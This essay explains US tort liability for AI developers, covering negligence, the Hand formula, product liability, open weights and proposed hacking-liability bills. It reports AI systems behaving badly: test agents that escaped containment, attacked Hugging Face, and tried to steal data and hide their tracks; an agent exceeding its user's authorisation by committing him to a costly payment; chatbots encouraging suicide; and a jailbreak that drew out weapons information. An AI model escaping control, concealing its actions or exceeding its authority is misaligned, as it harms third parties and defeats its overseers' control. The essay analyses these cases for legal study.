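# Tort liability for AI developers, from everyday harm to catastrophe

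## Tort law and the case for one rule covering everyday and catastrophic AI harm

Tort law lets people sue for money when they have suffered a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Tort suits arise from car accidents, punches, trespass, medical malpractice and defective products. In the last few years, American families have also sued the companies behind chatbots over suicides. Courts know how to value such losses in money. AI developers may also be creating far greater risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or losing control of a system, and some legal scholars want tort law to limit those risks as well. Others doubt that tort law can both compensate people for everyday harm and limit the risk of catastrophe.

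Tort liability can apply to AI without an AI statute. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges make by deciding cases and legislatures can change. Liability exists unless a legislature has removed it, as Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, and no American law exempts software as such. Which form of liability applies is less certain. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, clearly covers AI developers today.

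### What happens in a tort suit

The plaintiff in a tort case is the person who suffered the harm, or that person's estate. A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. A hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates each one. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose a firm sues because the worm wrecked its machines.

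- Duty: the developer owed the firm reasonable care. It owes this to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, so the firm need not be a customer.
- Breach: the developer fell short of that care, for instance because its containment was weaker than the industry's normal practice.
- Causation: the worm did the damage, and proper containment would have prevented it. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the developer's conduct, a requirement that lawyers call proximate cause.
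- Damage: the firm suffered a loss that the law recognises, here the ruined machines.

A judge decides questions of law, including whether the developer owed a duty, and a jury decides questions of fact, including whether the developer breached that duty and how much it must pay. A judge can overturn the jury's decision only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Often there are several possible defendants, such as one company that trains a model, another that adapts it to a task and a third that sells it to the public. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that in most states the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any liable defendant, though never more than that sum in total. That defendant can then recover the others' shares from them.

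Tort damages are normally compensatory, which in theory means enough money to leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. Lost wages are fairly easy to calculate. For pain and suffering, experts testify and the jury sets the amount. Punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's loss, currently require malice or recklessness. Few suits reach an award of either kind, because the parties usually settle. Garcia v. Character Technologies, an early chatbot case, survived the company's motion to dismiss in 2025, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it along with four related suits.

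### Compensation and deterrence

Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives people a reason to take care. These are separate aims, though in an ordinary case the same payment serves both. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Iskandar Haykel, 2025) considers a no-fault compensation fund as one option for harms done by AI agents. Such a fund would pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame, but if taxpayers financed it, it would give developers no added reason to be careful. Punitive damages, by contrast, are meant to influence what defendants do, and they go to a plaintiff who has already been fully compensated.

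Much of the disagreement over liability for catastrophic AI risk depends on whether a writer mainly wants to compensate victims or reduce the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear power companies could owe after an accident and made them insure up to the limit, which helps ensure there is money for victims. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the Act as a model for AI because a cap leaves the public to bear the losses from the worst outcomes. In Weil's view, the model makes sense only if liability is mainly a means of compensation. He wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe so that they have a reason to reduce it.

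Others see tort law as a matter of justice between the two parties, whatever its effects on society. Ramakrishnan thinks this idea is at the core of the doctrine, but he mostly sets it aside when writing about AI, partly because preventing harm plausibly matters far more than fairness between litigants when the risks are as large as a biological catastrophe.

### How a developer comes to buy too little safety

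The economic case for deterrence starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who create them. A developer might sell a product at a price that doesn't reflect the risk of its use hurting someone who took no part in the sale. Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers who suffer harm can go to a competitor, but third parties have no such leverage. Internalising an externality means making those who create the cost bear it.

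In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model that, without precautions, has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage to outsiders. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is $10 million. Testing costs $1 million and lowers the chance to 4 per cent. Safeguards cost another $2 million and lower it to 1 per cent. Delaying the release costs $2 million more and halves the remaining chance. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

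| Precautions | Spending | Expected harm | Spending plus all the harm | Spending plus a quarter of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Testing | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Testing and safeguards | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Testing, safeguards and delay | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.125 |

Testing and safeguards together have the lowest total cost, $4 million, when everyone's losses are counted. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm faces the same totals and makes the same choice. If it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, it stops at testing, because the safeguards would cost it $2 million and save it $750,000. Outsiders are then left with a 4 per cent chance of disaster, even though reducing it to 1 per cent was worth the cost. A fully liable developer still declines the delay, which costs $2 million and prevents only $500,000 of expected harm, and society is better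 off as a result.

More generally, the developer picks the level of spending *x* that minimises *x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *H*, where *H* is the size of the harm, *p*(*x*) is its probability at that level of spending, and *s* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. That level is also best for society when *s* is 1, but *s* is often lower. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and a bankrupt company pays only part of what it owes. The table also assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. Under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its incentive to spend depends largely on what courts count as reasonable.

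A tax could in principle serve the same purpose as liability. Weil accepts that a tax is the better tool for carbon emissions, because they are easy to measure but a particular flood cannot be traced to particular emissions. He thinks the risk added by an AI release is hard to measure in advance, but that it is easier afterwards to trace an injury to a particular system and the people who built and deployed it.

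### Everyday and catastrophic harm

Everyday harm means harm on a scale that courts routinely compensate, and it can include a death. Adam Raine's estate sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged the teenager to kill himself and that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. False statements by a chatbot can also cost people money. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled for Moffatt, though the defendant was the company using the chatbot, not its developer. Everyday harm also includes an AI agent hacking a company. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced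 models around the start of October 2026. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

Catastrophic harm means mass death, or losses larger than any defendant could pay. Legislators have needed more precise thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that would shield some developers from liability, applies to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, has special provisions for incidents that kill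 more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Loss of control is harder to define by the number of casualties. Another Illinois bill, summarised in the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, would require a developer to report any loss of control of a model that caused death or bodily injury, regardless of the number of victims.

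These legislative thresholds for catastrophe are well below the largest harms that a court could still make somebody pay for. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so 100 deaths come to roughly $1 billion, which a large AI company could pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, and in his own work he has put the limit of insurable harm as high as $1 trillion.

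### The argument for a single instrument

Everyday and catastrophic harm often get separate treatment. Haykel's report leaves catastrophes to one side. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Weil is the leading advocate of using liability for both. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

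1. Developers impose risks on other people.
2. The payments that developers expect to make change the precautions they take.
3. The same liability rule reaches harms of every size.
4. Plaintiffs can collect the money.
5. Precautions that developers buy to avoid payable harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that developers impose risks on others, but there is disagreement about how much others benefit. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, says that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that many benefits reach outsiders too, so a developer that had to pay for every harm but could not charge for every benefit might hold back models that do more good than damage. This is one of his main reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability.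 Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly.

Whether expected payments make developers safer is more contested. Weil expects a company that must pay for harm to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think AI liability could instead limit what firms owe without reducing the danger. They point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers brought in lawyers to keep incident findings out of later lawsuits and did little to improve their clients' security. Ramakrishnan worries that developers may avoid investigating their models' dangers because doing so creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the risks, and the threat of damages will do little to slow a company that is sure nothing will go wrong.

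In principle, the duty of care has no upper limit: the developer in the worm case owes the same care whether ten machines fail or ten million. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes restrict liability they regard as enormous or indeterminate. Some harms, such as election interference, fit badly into a claim for injury or property damage at any scale. Weil concedes that no court would hold Meta responsible for the harm if Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead. Legislators can also stop the rule from applying above a chosen level of harm, as the Illinois shield would for developers that met its conditions.

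Almost everyone, including Weil, agrees that the problem with the argument is collecting the money. According to the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024), most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Tort law cannot compensate victims in those cases, but it could still deter developers by changing how they behave beforehand. There are two ways to do this without collecting for the catastrophe itself. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the larger risk when it is exposed by a smaller accident whose damages they can pay. Or the precautions that ordinary suits encourage might happen to guard against catastrophe as well.

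Both routes need some overlap between the measures that prevent small harms and those that prevent very large ones. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide may do nothing to stop a model from deceiving its developers, while better ways to find out what a model will do might help with both. Weil sees no strong reason to expect the overlap to fail, but he admits it could. In an online comment, he granted that liability might push companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. An economic model by Chen and colleagues also gives some reason for doubt. In that model, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

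## Negligence and the duty of reasonable care

A developer is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable person would take in its position. The standard is objective, so a sincere belief that a model was safe is no defence if a reasonable developer would have known it was unsafe. The standard does not require perfect safety, no matter how much damage a model causes. The plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which Lawfare explains as a likelihood of more than 50 per cent.

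### How much care is reasonable

Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as an inequality, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires a precaution if

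*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the probability of that loss. If a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, *P* is the amount by which the probability falls.

Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The test would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 million, from $5 million to $500,000, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If a second $1 million test would then cut the chance from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by only $450,000, and a reasonable developer could skip it.

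A developer that understands this has a strong reason to run the first test, because spending $1 million on it avoids $5 million in expected damages. If the loss happens anyway, the developer owes nothing. The victims bear the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, which the developer would bear under strict liability.

The arithmetic depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. A $1 million test that might prevent a $500 million loss is worth running only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the developer's expert persuades the jury that the chance was 0.1 per cent and that the test would have cut it to 0.01 per cent, then skipping the test was reasonable. Courts have no long record of frontier models causing losses of this size to help them decide which expert is right. In practice, judges usually tell jurors to think about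 what a reasonable person would have done and don't mention the formula. The formula is more useful for organising an argument about care than for calculating an answer.

The burden of a precaution can also include what other people lose because of it. A filter that stops a model from helping criminals break into computers may also stop it from helping people defend those computers. A court can weigh that loss in a negligence case, which is part of why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence.

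### Whether a developer owes strangers a duty

In the RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that developers already face a considerable risk of liability under ordinary tort law. For physical injury and property damage, as in the worm case, it rarely matters that the victim was a stranger.

Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law generally does not make developers compensate others for economic injuries from bad code. The duty to avoid causing emotional distress is also narrow. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company's AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because the developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim against the developer or anyone else. The same is true of a child who suffers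 severe distress after a chatbot foreseeably engages them in sexualised conversation. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem, because a human who did these things would have committed a recognised wrong.

He proposes extending the duty using rules that already exist for people. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if the agents were legal persons. Courts could also recognise a duty not to release models that violate clear expectations of safety. Under either version, the plaintiff would still have to show carelessness. Courts have kept duties about economic loss narrow partly because such losses can spread to an indefinite number of people. Tying the new duty to conduct that resembles a crime or an intentional tort would limit it somewhat.

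In some states, even a plaintiff with a physical injury can lose at the duty stage, because judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable before they recognise a duty. If a hospital's AI scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and the patient dies, the developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular error. If the judge agrees, no jury hears the case. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that courts should ask a broader question and accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. He limits the proposal to personal injury by agents that work with little or no human oversight, and he would leave detailed inquiries into the facts to later stages of the case, to limit liability.

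Abungu justifies this by arguing that opacity results from developers' choices. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can interpret and predict, so in Abungu's view they should not escape liability by pleading that their system was unpredictable. This is persuasive if a developer passed over a more predictable design that could have done the same job. For the most capable models there may be no such design, and then the complaint is that the developer built the model at all. Courts in negligence cases usually consider how carefully someone carried out an activity, and seldom decide that the activity itself was unreasonable.

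### Breach when nobody can make a model reliable

Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises the further difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may be unable to eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. If so, a developer could do everything a court would ask and still release something dangerous. Unlike a plaintiff injured by faulty brakes, who can often point to a better brake, a plaintiff injured by a language model cannot point to a model that never misbehaves, or to a line of code that someone should have written differently. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, a vast array of numbers produced by training that people largely cannot interpret.

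Most arguments about breach will therefore concern the precautions the developer took with the model. The RAND primer suggests that developers evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, train them to limit unsafe behaviour, monitor use of the models they host, and protect the weights from theft. A plaintiff can argue that any of these precautions was missing or inadequate, or that releasing the model was unreasonable. A developer that knows it cannot make an agent reliable may be careless to give that agent access to bank accounts, although the same agent might be safe enough for drafting letters.

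The plaintiff needs the developer's internal records to show what the developer did. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs in the worst cases to find enough evidence to reach a jury, but the search costs money, the uncertainty lowers what they can get in a settlement, and some may never sue. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for cases such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide. The plaintiff would show that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, and the jury could infer carelessness from that alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

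Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. Harm from language models fits that description less well, since even a carefully built model will sometimes produce appalling output. Ramakrishnan's milder version allows for this by letting the jury decide that the developer may still have taken reasonable care.

### Industry custom and published safety policies

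When most companies in an industry take a precaution, courts usually treat failing to take it as strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey therefore warn that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices without substituting something equally rigorous. Careful companies can also influence the standard for others by publicising new procedures and having industry bodies adopt them.

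Regulation also affects the standard of care. If a developer broke a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance usually doesn't rule out negligence, unless the legislature has said that it should.

Custom is a less reliable guide in a young industry with only a few leading companies. Those companies may have adopted a practice because it works, or because it is cheap and competitors do the same. Following custom is good evidence of care, but American courts can still find the whole industry careless.

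A company's own safety policy may bind it more closely than its rivals' practices do. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before giving it internet access, then skips the test to meet a launch date. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, though the breach is not automatically negligence because the rules might demand more than reasonable care. The policy still helps the plaintiff show that the company knew about the danger, had identified a precaution and thought it practical. A company that takes on a protective task can also have a duty under tort law to do it carefully, particularly if other people relied on it.

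This gives companies a reason to write vague policies. At least in California and New York, frontier developers can no longer avoid the problem by having no policy, because both states now require them to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Under one version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a model would malfunction if it acted against its developer's specific intentions, so a published description of how the model should behave would help a plaintiff prove the case.

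### What a developer has to foresee

Foreseeability comes up again after the judge recognises a duty. In deciding breach, the jury considers which risks a reasonable developer would have guarded against. In deciding proximate cause, it considers whether the injury was the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. At both stages, much depends on how broadly the event is described. Abungu gives the example of a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps and ignites something nearby. The plaintiff will describe this as a household agent starting a fire, while the developer will describe the exact sequence of computations that led to it, which nobody had seen before.

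Courts have generally described a harm broadly when its type was predictable, and several scholars want them to do the same for AI. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it did not foresee the specific harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure that courts will be consistent. They note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

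Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. But as Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI*, the law does not specify how a court should divide responsibility between developer and user. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people, and the developer had built an agent that could commit him to a large payment without checking first.

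Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. A developer's duty would include making the agent confirm important steps and keep adequate records. This account of reasonable care is workable for an agent running errands, where the user's instructions set a boundary. It is less useful when the agent harms a stranger while doing exactly what the user wanted.

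### Criminal misuse and open weights

If a criminal uses a model to hurt someone, the developer will argue that the criminal, not the developer, was the legally responsible cause. According to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, most American courts reject that argument if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Some require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and some decline to impose liability even then. Years of public warnings about misuse help plaintiffs, as do the precautions that leading developers already take. Developers can answer that many of the predicted harms have never happened.

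Guns may be the closest comparison. States have disagreed about whether manufacturers should be liable for mass shootings, and courts have sometimes protected them from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because judges thought it would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in similar ways, so a developer could be held liable in one state but not in another for the same attack.

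Open-weight models make the problem more serious because anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor what happens next or take the model back. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes how the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model then produced dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks, assassination and biological weapons.

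Because people are known to strip safeguards from open models, a developer will struggle to argue that the alteration was unforeseeable. It has two better arguments. The first is that the release made no difference, because the criminal could have got equivalent help from another free model. To rebut this, the plaintiff must show that this model gave help the others could not. The second is that releasing the weights was reasonable. The same report mentions a letter from more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models because they strengthen defences and increase transparency.

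Under the Hand formula, the loss of those benefits is part of the burden of withholding the weights. Whether that burden outweighs the expected harm from release depends on the model. A developer that published the weights after testing the model and finding little dangerous ability would have a strong defense. A developer would struggle to show reasonable care if it published without testing, or after finding that the model could substantially help someone build a weapon.

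### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test of advanced models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A later investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents also tried to steal data and hide their tracks, according to 葉.

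The direct victim was Hugging Face, a third party to OpenAI's test. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the allocation of liability an open question. Suppose Hugging Face sued for negligence.

Duty could be the hardest element to establish, even though OpenAI was plainly the developer and had put an outside company at risk. The victim of an intrusion may lose staff time and customers and have to pay investigators, without suffering any physical damage. If Hugging Face's losses were of this kind, the general rule Musser describes would bar its claim unless it could show damage to property or find an exception. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would fit the case well, since a person who broke into another company's computers in this way would be committing a crime.

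To establish breach, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have isolated the test more securely, watched the agents more closely or stopped them sooner. OpenAI would want to show that its containment matched or exceeded what other leading developers used. The Hand formula seems to favour strict precautions, because OpenAI was deliberately running powerful models whose behaviour it didn't yet know, and a test environment can be restricted without depriving the public of anything. The court would need OpenAI's records and expert testimony to determine how much extra security would have cost and whether it would have worked. Under the malfunction doctrine, the escape and attack would be enough for Hugging Face's claim to reach a jury.

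OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues had published their worm hypothetical in May 2024, and although the details differ, it involved the same danger of weak containment during a test.

Causation looks easier to prove, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack, and no outside criminal came between its test and the intrusion. But the agents exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault and should recover less.

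Negligence covers this kind of accident, while product liability may not, because it generally concerns things a company has sold or distributed and OpenAI was still testing these models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the wider point that AI risks arise during development as well as after adoption. Any later defendant would find it harder to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable, because by the beginning of October 2026 AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside companies or government websites, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

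Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents so far establish who pays for the damage done by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

### Hacking law and the AI Agent Accountability Act

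The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue and recover the cost of responding to an attack. But its hacking offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, for example by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents that did so are not legal persons. The statute also rules out civil suits for negligently designed software.

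Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that hacking laws require proof of intent because legislators wrote them with human perpetrators in mind. He thought state tort law could adapt to cases involving AI, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, they said it would ensure that the operators and developers of AI agents are "held liable for hacking incidents". The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create both civil and criminal liability. 葉 gives the most detailed account of its terms:

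- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.
- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The bill would judge developers by something close to the ordinary test for negligence instead of by their intent. Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, a court would first ask whether OpenAI should have known that its models could hack. Many capable coding models can, so this condition would probably exclude few frontier developers. The dispute would then be whether the test environment had reasonable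 safeguards, which is also the question of breach in a negligence suit.

The bill could still make a large practical difference, because a claim under the hacking statute would not be subject to the general tort rule against recovering purely economic losses. Congress would presumably have to narrow the existing bar on suits over negligent software design, since a claim about missing safeguards is very close to such a suit.

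The criminal penalties are harder to justify. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. Developers cannot easily predict which safeguards a jury will consider reasonable, especially for a new technology. The RAND primer warns that uncertainty about civil liability alone could make some developers too cautious, and the threat of prison would add to that pressure. Civil liability would already give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, and prosecutors could reserve criminal charges for people who knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

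### Precautions that nobody has tried

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil criticises current law for requiring provable negligence. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on research that might reveal how to detect when a model is deceiving its testers. No other company is doing this research, and it may fail. If the developer does nothing and a deceptive model later causes harm, the plaintiff would have to convince a jury that a reasonable company would have funded the research and that the results would probably have prevented the harm, which would be very hard. The developer can therefore expect to save $50 million without adding much to the damages it might owe, even if the research would have been an excellent investment for society.

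The usual reply is that courts have raised standards of care before. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for the loss of two coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast, because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old patient a simple glaucoma test, although doctors did not routinely test people under 40.

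These cases show that a developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors were equally careless. A court could require a containment method that exists but that no developer uses. The cases help less with the research project, because the radio and the glaucoma test already existed and were cheap. A court might find that a developer should have investigated a known danger, but the plaintiff would still have to prove what the investigation would have found.

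Courts may also be slow to raise the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that frequent settlements give courts few chances to make new law. Judges may get some help from the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law they often follow. Its project on AI liability has Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as reporters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

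Once one company has published a safety method and shown that it works, a plaintiff can ask why another company did not use it. The company that invented the method must also keep using it or explain to a jury why it stopped. Negligence law therefore gives developers a reason to adopt each other's safety methods, but much less reason to pay for the research that produces them.

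## Product liability and defective design

Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. The jury judges the product itself, whereas in a negligence case it judges the developer's conduct. American courts generally let foreseeable bystanders sue as well as buyers. Product liability could help people injured by AI systems, because they might not have to prove which precaution a company neglected. They would instead have to prove that the system is a product and that it was defective.

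### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect is present in every unit. The product is what its maker intended, but the design itself is unreasonably dangerous.
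- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

The manufacturing defect category fits AI models poorly, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so there is no sound copy to compare with the flawed one. A plaintiff could instead compare the model with its developer's published description, as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but a court that accepted this would make developers liable for a great deal of misbehaviour, however careful they had been. The usual response is to treat a flaw present in every copy as a design defect.

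A warning works only if it reaches someone who would act on it. A parent who reads that a chatbot can encourage self-harm might keep a child away from it. A stranger injured by somebody else's AI agent never sees the warning, and a terrorist would ignore it. The argument about AI products is therefore mostly about design.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness. In many states the plaintiff must show this by describing a reasonable alternative design, a practical one that would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful. The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula, with the cost of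 the alternative design as the burden.

States differ over which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in 2015 and declined to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design. California allows either test, and since 1978 its risk-utility test has shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs greatly when nobody can measure the risks well. But in 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which ordinary users can tell from everyday experience how safely the product should perform.

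### Applying the tests to Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages in his conversations with ChatGPT for self-harm content, and that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

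The parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A court would take this claim in stages:

1. Was the use foreseeable? Raine began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. A company that offers a conversational product to teenagers can foresee both.
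2. Do ordinary users know how safe the product should be? The parents can say that nobody needs an engineer to tell them a homework assistant shouldn't help a child plan his death. OpenAI can say that ordinary people have no settled idea of how a language model behaves over months of conversation. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the test does not apply.
3. Did the product fall short? The jury would set the worst replies against the referrals to crisis services.

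One weakness of the consumer expectations test is that expectations can fall. The more news stories people read about chatbots encouraging suicide, the easier it becomes to argue that an ordinary consumer would expect that behavior.

For the risk-utility test, the parents would propose an alternative design, such as a chatbot that ends the conversation and offers a crisis line once the monitoring detects a serious risk. They have good evidence that this was practical. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

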